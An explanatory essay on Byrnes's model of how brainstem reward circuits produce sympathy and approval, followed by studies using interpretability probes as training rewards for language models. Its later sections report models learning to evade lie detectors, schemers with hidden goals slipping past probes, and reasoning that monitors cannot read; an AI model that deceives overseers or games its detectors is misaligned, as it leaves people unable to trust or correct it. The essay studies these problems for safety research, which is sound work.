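Suppose seeing a big spider gives a reward of −10, and not seeing one gives 0. A person who sees a spider and closes their eyes then gets a reward of 0. At first their value function still assigns the situation a low value, perhaps −8, because it resembles seeing a spider. But if the estimate moves a tenth of the way toward 0 each time this happens, it will be about −1 after 20 times. The person will have learned that closing their eyes solves the problem.

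Now suppose a predictor also feeds into the reward function, and the thought of a nearby spider gives a reward of −6. The penalty continues when the person closes their eyes, so their value function settles near −6 and they keep wanting to get away from the spider. In most AI systems, only the value function or the policy applies past lessons to new situations. In Byrnes's model, the reward function does too, so a person can receive a reward or a penalty just by thinking.

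The predictor could make the same mistake as the value function, by learning that closed eyes mean no alarm. Byrnes proposes that the steering part prevents this by controlling when the predictor learns. The predictor updates while the person is paying attention to what they see, but when they are remembering or imagining, it produces an output without updating.

Attention also helps the predictor learn the right association. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a concert, an inborn reflex pulls their attention to the spider before the predictor updates, so they learn to fear spiders rather than concerts.

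### Caring about people who aren't there

Byrnes thinks concern for other people works in a similar way. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking by switching on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". A predictor learns which thoughts go with this signal, so thinking of an absent friend can switch it on too.

The predictor updates only when a person is physically present. If it also updated while someone was thinking about an absent friend, with no face or voice to set off the detectors, it would learn that such thoughts have nothing to do with people. Concern for absent friends would fade, like the fear of unseen spiders. Restricting updates in this way is an example of the selective limits on learning that Byrnes suggests for AI agents.

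The steering part also has to find out how the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that it uses a predictor trained on the person's own feelings. Suppose someone notices that their boss, Zoe, looks tense:

1. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to signals from its own body.
2. The parts of the cortex that model feelings settle on whatever fits the current thought, which is about Zoe. They now represent stress.
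3. The predictor has learned from the person's own stress what this activity means, and it reports stress.
4. Because the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the steering part treats the stress as Zoe's.

Two more signals determine what reward follows. One records whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other is bodily arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Reduced to a rough formula, the reward is

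$$r \approx a \cdot f \cdot p$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is arousal. If a friend seems to be in pain ($p = -3$) and the stakes are high ($a = 2$, $f = 1$), the reward is −6. If the person in pain is an enemy ($f = -1$), it is +6. The same circuit therefore produces compassion and spite.

Byrnes is most confident in the division into two parts, the inborn detectors, and the predictors, all of which he considers rock-solid. He is fairly confident in his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, but he calls his proposals for specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best".

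### Sympathy, approval and pride

*Social drives 1* divides the rewards from this circuit into four types:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to be pleased with me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

The desire for approval can come from the same circuit rather than a separate one. The detectors respond strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The circuit therefore often fires when Zoe's feelings are about me, so I come to want her to feel good about me in particular.

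Sympathy makes it feel bad to see someone suffer, so people want to relieve the suffering, but they can also escape the feeling by looking away. Byrnes lists other ways to escape it, such as seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than human or as not really suffering. People who do this are gaming their own reward function, much as an AI might learn to evade a detector for deceptive thoughts. But people don't always look away. Byrnes thinks this is partly because anxiety holds their attention and partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

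Sympathy can also lead people to make others happy against their will. Byrnes's examples are slipping antidepressants into someone's drink and, historically, lobotomies. He thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this, since the victims would object.

Approval makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. It also encourages flattery and hiding mistakes, so it resembles the rewards that Byrnes expects to teach concealment. Unlike them, it also gives people a little reward when they merely imagine being seen. Byrnes calls the resulting feeling pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a bit of it whenever they wear a pair, even alone. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

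Byrnes also uses the desire for approval to explain much of the good behavior that nobody sees. A person who is certain that a misdeed will stay secret still has a faint sense of what discovery would be like, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may feel uneasy despite knowing that it can't get out. But Byrnes says this effect may be very small, and he gives reasons to expect people to break norms when they are confident of getting away with it. Approval alone is therefore weak support for the claim that people behave well unobserved. Sympathy is better support because it doesn't depend on discovery.

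### What the animal studies measured

Several laboratory findings fit the model, though none of the experiments was designed to test it. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the mouse brain. They sorted the cells into 4,998 types, 97 percent of them types of neuron. The midbrain had the greatest variety of types, followed by the hypothalamus and the rest of the brainstem (the pons and medulla).

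In Marblestone's interpretation, a general learning system can repeat one fairly simple design, while a large set of inborn rules needs many specialized cells. But the atlas records cells' gene activity and position, not what they do. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and reflexes, so it would need specialized cells even if it played no part in training the cortex.

Research on loneliness comes closer to showing an inborn social reward. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) housed female mice alone for up to five days, then reunited them with their former cagemates. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its companion, and an hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

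The researchers found two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one active during isolation and the other during reunion. Switching on the isolation cells with light made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided a chamber where the researchers switched these cells on, which suggests the activity feels bad. Silencing the cells reduced the social rebound after isolation. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) also linked hypothalamic neurons to social behavior after isolation, with effects that depended on sex and context.

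This is good evidence that the steering part contains a social drive, which works much like the simulated drives for food and warmth. But a lonely mouse needs contact, and the experiments show that it relies on touch to tell whether it has company. It could behave this way without caring how its companion feels. Byrnes also assigns loneliness and compassion to different circuits.

The reunion cells do not seem to be the "thinking of a person" signal, which he had guessed might be in the same region of the hypothalamus. Their activity was specific to reunion. A strange female, a pup and a castrated male did not produce the same response, although a general detector of other mice should react to all three.

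Rats provide some evidence about helping. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, or freed a trapped rat if they were friendly with its kind. He admits that neither result requires his circuit, because a rat might find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

### Songbirds and flies

A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practices for weeks until his own song matches it. Nobody gives him food for singing well, so his brain has to supply the reward. Researchers tested this by playing a burst of sound over one syllable of a bird's song, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. Dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals in many animals, became less active after a distorted syllable and more active after an undistorted one.

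The response also depends on what the bird expects. The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers distorted one syllable 50 percent of the time and another 20 percent. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first syllable and 0.8 from the second. A clean performance therefore exceeds the expected value by 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.2 for the second, and the dopamine neurons responded more strongly to clean performances of the first. Kasdin and Duffy (2025) call this signal a performance prediction error.

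Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, compared male birds singing alone with males singing to a female. They scored how differently dopamine responded to clean and distorted syllables. In the part of the striatum that specializes in song, the average score was 7.4 when the males sang alone and 3.4 when a female was there, so dopamine responded less strongly to a male's own mistakes when he had an audience.

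The female's reactions mattered more. Her calls during his song produced an average dopamine response of 4.5, compared with 1.9 when he wasn't singing. Recorded calls and knocking sounds had no reliable effect. The stronger response during song is a little like Byrnes's approval reward, since a call at that time is more likely to be about the singer. But the dopamine signal follows a real call rather than an imagined opinion, and courtship is enough to explain why a male would find the call rewarding.

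The studies show that a brain can reward an animal for matching a memory, and can change what it rewards depending on the company the animal is in. Marblestone adds that the bird must first have learned something like one of Byrnes's predictors, which judges how well the song matches the memory. Roeser and colleagues recorded the dopamine signal where it arrived, but did not record the circuit that compares the song with the memory. Vikram Gadagkar, one of the lead researchers, told the Zuckerman Institute that it was still unknown whether similar systems help people learn to speak or play an instrument.

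Evidence from birds and flies also casts doubt on the idea that a brain uses one number as its reward. In the birds, song errors strongly affected dopamine in the song area but hardly affected it in a neighboring part of the striatum. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartment of the fly's center for learning associations. Marblestone takes this as a sign that brains have long trained many separate predictors. The wiring fits that idea, but it doesn't show that any of the signals concern another fly's welfare.

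### Objections to the model

Some neuroscientists object to describing the brain as a reinforcement learner. According to Byrnes, Eli Sennesh thinks the term suggests that reward is a thing in the environment and that the brain maximizes a discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes answers that he means a signal inside the brain, and that psychologists used the term for learning from consequences long before computer scientists did. His answer settles the dispute over the word, but not whether people maximize their rewards. If they don't, their decency may depend partly on how they learn, and an AI that maximizes the same rewards more thoroughly might turn out worse.

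Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy didn't have to evolve as a special ability, because a brain that has learned to rate its own pain as bad will naturally rate someone else's pain as bad too. *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes's reply, says that being in pain and seeing someone else in pain are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, an AI might acquire some empathy from an ordinary reward function. On Byrnes's view, the AI would soon unlearn any such empathy because another person's pain wouldn't reduce its reward.

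Morality might also come mainly from culture. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children absorb many mental skills from the people around them, and one reader, citing her work, suggested to Byrnes that they might absorb kindness the same way, without a reward. Byrnes replied that people in every culture know they could be mean or dishonest instead, so they must have some motive for choosing not to be. His model still gives culture a large role, since the approval reward makes people adopt whatever norms their friends and idols hold, including ruthless ones. How well an AI with such a reward behaved would therefore depend on the people it admired.

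Human cruelty is a more serious problem for an argument that starts from human kindness. Changing the sign of $f$ in the formula above turns compassion into pleasure at someone's suffering. Byrnes also suspects that psychopathy results from unusually low arousal. If $a$ is close to zero, sympathy and approval nearly disappear, while hunger and other drives remain at full strength. If he is right, a single wrong setting can produce a capable person who doesn't care about anyone.

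A designer could keep $f$ positive so that the AI never sees anyone as an enemy. Byrnes finds this attractive but worries that an AI that never felt anger or spite might fail to recognize them in others, because it would read other people's feelings with predictors trained on its own feelings. He has considered including such emotions at a very low level, or only during training.

Ordinary kindness has mostly been tested among people of roughly equal power. Byrnes notes that powerful people often surround themselves with flatterers, as we would expect if they desire approval. Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligent AI.

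The theory is also hard to test. A reader of *Social drives 1* raised apparent exceptions, such as envy of a friend and guilt over something nobody will discover. When Byrnes explained each one, the reader said he seemed to be adding parts to the model as he went. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact and said that much of his answer was early brainstorming. He doubts that psychology experiments would help, because he could explain either result, which means neither would support the theory. For example, people with stage fright might look at the audience's eyes more than others do, because eye contact causes the fear, or less, because they avoid it.

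He is more hopeful about tracing connections in the brain. Researchers could find the brainstem's face detector, follow its outputs, and check each target for a signal that responds to other people. This would be easier with a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which he expects to be possible within years.

### From a sketch to a program

Byrnes wants an explanation precise enough to write as rough computer code. The third version of his paper, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (May 2026), still has "a sketch" in its title and doesn't include a program.

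Asterisk describes a 2012 computational model of how infants might learn to recognize hands. The model starts with a simple inborn detector for moments when one object makes another move, and labels the likely cause as a hand. With an inborn face detector as well, it can work out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. As in Byrnes's predictors, a crude inborn signal trains a better learned one, but this model learns visual skills and has no reward for caring about anyone.

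*Correctness is its own reward*, a 2025 paper on zebra finches, addresses how a learner could build its own reward function by comparing what it hears with a target. The finch's target is a fixed memory of a song, whereas a reward for sympathy would need to track another individual's changing feelings.

An agent built on Byrnes's model would have to infer how people feel from its own learned concepts. The simulated agents that felt something like guilt in the game Cleanup didn't have to do this, because the program gave each agent the number of apples the others had collected. The designer of an agent built on Byrnes's model would also have to choose the inborn detectors, decide when each predictor may learn, and set the strength of every drive.

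## Experiments that compute rewards from a language model's internal states

In Byrnes's model of the brain, learned predictors link the reward function to unlabeled concepts. Researchers can build similar links in a language model by recording its internal activity and training a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from that activity. Several groups have used probes in training, either to provide the reward directly or to improve the data the reward is based on.

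### How a probe becomes a reward

As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as true and false claims, record these numbers, and find weights that separate the two groups. The simplest kind of probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the same function that turns reward differences into probabilities. Suppose the list has only three numbers, 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, the weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, and $b$ is zero. The sum is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the probe gives the claim a 60 percent chance of being true. A training program can use that probability as the reward.

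Probes need little training data because the network has already computed most of the information they use. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to grade answers against rubrics. A frozen model, whose weights no longer change, reads an answer together with one rubric item, and the probe outputs the probability that the answer satisfies that item. The 3,766 labels used to train the reward probe cost about $2.43.

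A probe that classifies test examples accurately can still make a poor reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to train a model that writes practice tasks, points out that such a probe may give nearly the same score to every task the model currently writes. The model then learns almost nothing, as happens with GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong.

### The Goodfire study

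In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Goodfire develops tools for finding out what goes on inside neural networks. The usual way of penalizing hallucinations takes a lot of work, because a judge has to look up every claim in a long answer.

The model in training was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. It answered questions about subjects such as biology, law and history, from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, searched the web and labeled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. It also graded Gemma's attempts to deal with its false claims. The researchers trained four probes to imitate these judgments:

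1. The first marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. The second estimates the probability that a claim is a hallucination.
3. The third grades retractions.
4. The fourth grades corrections.

When the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma gets a separate prompt that asks whether it wants to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Suppose it wrote that a bridge opened in 1848, and the true date is 1858. A good retraction tells the reader that the date is probably wrong, and a good correction also supplies the right one. The reward is a product:

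$$r = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma scores the first two factors by reading the text. Because the factors are multiplied, an unreadable correction gets zero reward, however high its probe score. Retracting is easier to learn than correcting, so the training program also adjusted a penalty during training to target about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, using the same technique that kept the courier within its damage limit.

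In training, the grading probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the learning model's text, not the activity of the learning model itself. Training cannot alter the copy, so the learning model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

With the full system running, hallucinations fell by 58 percent. Prasad and colleagues divide this into three parts:

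| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less without any help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training alone removes 10. Removing another 48 depends on a system that monitors the model as it writes, interrupts it and inserts the model's corrections into the answer. For each correction or retraction, this system has the model write 32 versions and uses the probes to pick one.

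When the researchers ran the probes on the original Gemma, before this training, and put its corrections into the answers, hallucinations fell by roughly 31 percent. The trained model achieved about the same reduction when its corrections were left out of the answers. So the probes can produce around half of the 58 percent reduction without being used as a reward. The results are good evidence that probes are useful, but weaker evidence for using them as rewards.

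Some of the 35 points may also reflect caution, since answers with corrections contained about 59 checkable claims on average, compared with about 64 from the original model. Caution in this sense doesn't explain the 10 points from training, because the trained model on its own made as many claims as the original.

The monitoring caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42 percent of those. Gemini produced both the training labels and the final count, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would not appear in the results. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

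Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The probes also worked better than asking Gemma to score its own writing. In one test, the original Gemma wrote 256 versions of each correction or retraction, and the researchers picked the best using either the probes or Gemma's scores from 1 to 10. The versions picked using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's internal activity evidently contains information about its mistakes that is missing from its written scores.

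### Whether a frozen copy can reveal what the agent thinks

A reward from a probe looks at first like the kind Byrnes wants, a non-behaviorist reward, which depends partly on what the agent is thinking. But the Goodfire reward has the form

$$r = g(f_0(x, y))$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the text the trained model wrote, $f_0$ is the frozen copy's activity as it reads them, and $g$ is the probe together with the other scores. The trained model's own activity appears nowhere in the formula. Two models that write the same sentence get the same reward, even if one of them represents the sentence as true and the other as false. By Byrnes's definition the reward is therefore behaviorist. It is closer to an ordinary reward model, which is often a language model with a small added layer that outputs a number.

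Probing the copy instead of the trained model probably makes little difference for detecting hallucinations. Both learned the same facts, so if the copy's activity indicates doubt about a date, the trained model's activity probably does too. The difference would be large for detecting scheming. If a model acquires a hidden goal during training and then writes that it only wants to help, a probe on the copy would have only that sentence as evidence, because the copy never acquired the goal.

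A designer could instead compute the reward from the trained model's own activity. The reward would then depend on the agent's thoughts, but training could change the activity that the probe measures along with the behavior that the reward is meant to improve. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* gives this as its reason for using a frozen model. In the Goodfire study, the grading probes still ranked corrections about equally well on the trained model's activity and on the copy's. But training had not rewarded the model for changing that activity, and Prasad and colleagues say that further training might change the result.

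### Subtracting an unwanted concept from the reward

Interpretability tools can also show a designer what a reward is likely to teach before training starts. Bhalla and colleagues take a set of comparisons and use a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many separate features that people can often name. They then test which features are significantly more common in the preferred answers. A developer who finds an unwanted concept among them can subtract it from the reward:

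$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly the answer expresses the concept, which a probe can measure, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. Suppose raters tend to prefer a cheerful tone. A cheerful answer has a reward of 1.5 and a cheerfulness score of 0.8, while a more useful plain one has a reward of 1.0 and a score of 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected rewards are 0.7 for the cheerful answer and 0.9 for the plain one, so training now favors the plain one. Reversing the sign of the correction strengthens a trait the developer wants.

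Bhalla and colleagues show that three other methods have a similar effect. The developer can remove the examples that express the concept, ask for the trait in the training prompts (the inoculation prompting mentioned earlier), or push the model's internal activity toward the trait during training. In the last two cases, the prompt or the push already accounts for the trait, so the model is less likely to learn it as a habit.

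The researchers tested the methods by planting traits such as overconfidence and formality in 5 percent of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits, though removing individual words was less reliable for traits that spread across a whole answer. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the traits themselves. With real data, someone first has to recognize that a concept is unwanted, and subtracting the wrong one would remove something the raters had good reason to prefer.

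This use of interpretability corrects a reward that reflects the raters' quirks, which is a different failure from the one Byrnes describes. The concept score still measures the answer, not why the model gave it.

### Lie detectors in the labeling of training data

Two studies from the research group FAR.AI deal with deception more directly. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) start from the problem that raters may prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth. Having experts check every answer would cost too much, so the researchers use a probe to choose which answers the experts should check.

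They created about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an AI app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, and the deceptive one says all is well and mentions that usage is up 12 percent.

The procedure has four steps:

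1. Experts label a small share of the examples, usually 5 percent, as truthful or deceptive.
2. The researchers train a lie detector on these labels. It is a simple probe on the middle layer of the original model.
3. The detector checks the remaining answers. Experts judge those it flags, and cheaper raters, who can't spot the lies, judge the rest.
4. The resulting comparisons train the model in the usual way.

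The researchers simulated the raters by assigning fixed rewards of 2 to a lie that the detector misses, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it catches. Under the standard formula for comparisons, the raters choose a missed lie over the truth 73 percent of the time and a caught lie over the truth 12 percent of the time. If the detector catches 90 percent of lies, raters choose the lie in 0.1 × 73 + 0.9 × 12 = 18 percent of comparisons. Telling the truth is therefore the better general rule, but lying still gets a higher reward wherever the detector fails. Byrnes's argument about concealment implies that this situation will lead to trouble.

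Training of this kind has sometimes taught models to evade the lie detector and sometimes made them honest. Cundy and Gleave found that honesty was more likely when the detector was accurate, among other conditions, and they recommend using one that catches more than 90 percent of lies. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, it lied in only 8 percent of its answers.

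Training methods with less exploration also made honesty more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on existing comparisons without having the model write new answers. With detectors of realistic accuracy, models trained this way lied less than 25 percent of the time. Honesty was also more likely with a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, the $\beta$ term in the standard objective. The researchers are unsure whether a strong penalty is practical at the largest scale, since developers of reasoning models use weaker and weaker ones.

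In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They kept each model about equally close to its starting point, so that larger models could not change more than smaller ones.

Larger models were more honest. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies during labeling, undetected lies fell from 34 percent of answers for the smallest Llama to 14 percent for the largest. The trend was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80 percent of lies. Larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning began, and this contributed about as much to the trend as what the reward model had learned to prefer. The result therefore doesn't show that detectors alone will remain effective as models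 become more capable.

One version of the method gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 without asking an expert, so an honest answer that the detector flags by mistake gets the same penalty as a lie. When the detector was accurate, this version did about as well as the one that asks an expert.

These false alarms are the main practical obstacle. The table shows how often a detector that catches 90 percent of lies also flags honest answers, depending on the data used to build it.

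| Training data for the detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversations | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Conversations with pressure to deceive, from another dataset | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | Not given |

Out of 10,000 honest answers from Llama, the first detector would mistakenly send 30 to the experts and the last would send 1,400. A detector trained on text from other models can also fail on answers written by the model it checks. In one such test, the detector flagged more than half of the honest answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to invest first in varied and representative data for the detector.

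The setting is also easier than real oversight. Every lie contradicts something in the conversation, so a judge could find it by reading the text, and probes should be most valuable where that is impossible. The detector reads the original model's internal activity and affects only the labels. The reward model learns from those labels and scores text, so the reward does not depend on the internal states of the model being trained.

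Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other work that put deception probes directly into the reinforcement learning reward. In that work, a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model, or a suitable weight on the probe, kept the model from evading the probe. These experiments come closer to what Byrnes has in mind, but the same measures may not prevent evasion in more capable models.

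### Training on interpretability or keeping it for checking

Many safety researchers think that developers should not use interpretability in training. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of the best-known critics. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training favors both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique".

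The critics want to keep interpretability as a whole useful as an independent test of finished models, and a test is less informative about a model that was trained against it. Suppose 20 percent of models scheme, and a detector catches 90 percent of schemers and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest models. A model that passes then has a 2.6 percent chance of being a schemer. If training against the detector reduces the share of schemers it catches to 30 percent, and just as many models scheme as before, that chance rises to 16 percent.

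Training might also reduce the share of schemers. If it cuts that share from 20 percent to 5 percent, a model that passes the weakened detector has a 3.7 percent chance of being a schemer, not much higher than before. But the developer would see a passing model whether or not the share had fallen, and would need another test to find out.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. The company wants to go well beyond probe rewards and control what a model learns from each example. For instance, a developer who trains a model on arithmetic solutions written in pirate talk should be able to teach it the arithmetic without the pirate talk. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this fail, but argues that methods work better when they don't oppose what the model would otherwise learn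 from the data, and cites the hallucination study as evidence.

That evidence is relevant but limited, because Gemma could learn to give accurate corrections, and doing so earned more reward than anything else it found. A harder test would use a model that gains a lot by deceiving its overseers. It is also unclear whether a second set of tools would stay independent, since training that stops one tool from detecting a concept may also stop others that rely on the same activity.

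Supporters of the research add that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and that nobody has shown internal activity to be a worse proxy than behavior in every case. Some of them worry more about retraining the probe as the model changes than about using a fixed probe. Repeated retraining may leave the model with activity that no probe can read, while after training with a fixed probe, researchers may still be able to train a new one that can read the model. These supporters also consider a probe that discourages clumsy code less risky than one that penalizes deception, because developers have less need of the first to audit the model.

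Byrnes agrees with the critics about language models, where the same training changes both what a model believes and what it aims for. He thinks brains avoid the most direct form of the problem because they store beliefs and desires separately. A person's beliefs about a suffering friend come from trying to predict the world, and a reward computed from those beliefs changes only what the person wants. The reward therefore doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form that would escape detection. In February 2026 he added that such a reward could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the detector happened to miss. He thinks the approach is worth studying but may not work.

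Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers who only read text will miss more, and the need for an independent check is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites this trend in explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors in production that translate internal activity into words, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A developer who used them to compute rewards now would also be training models on the tools' errors.
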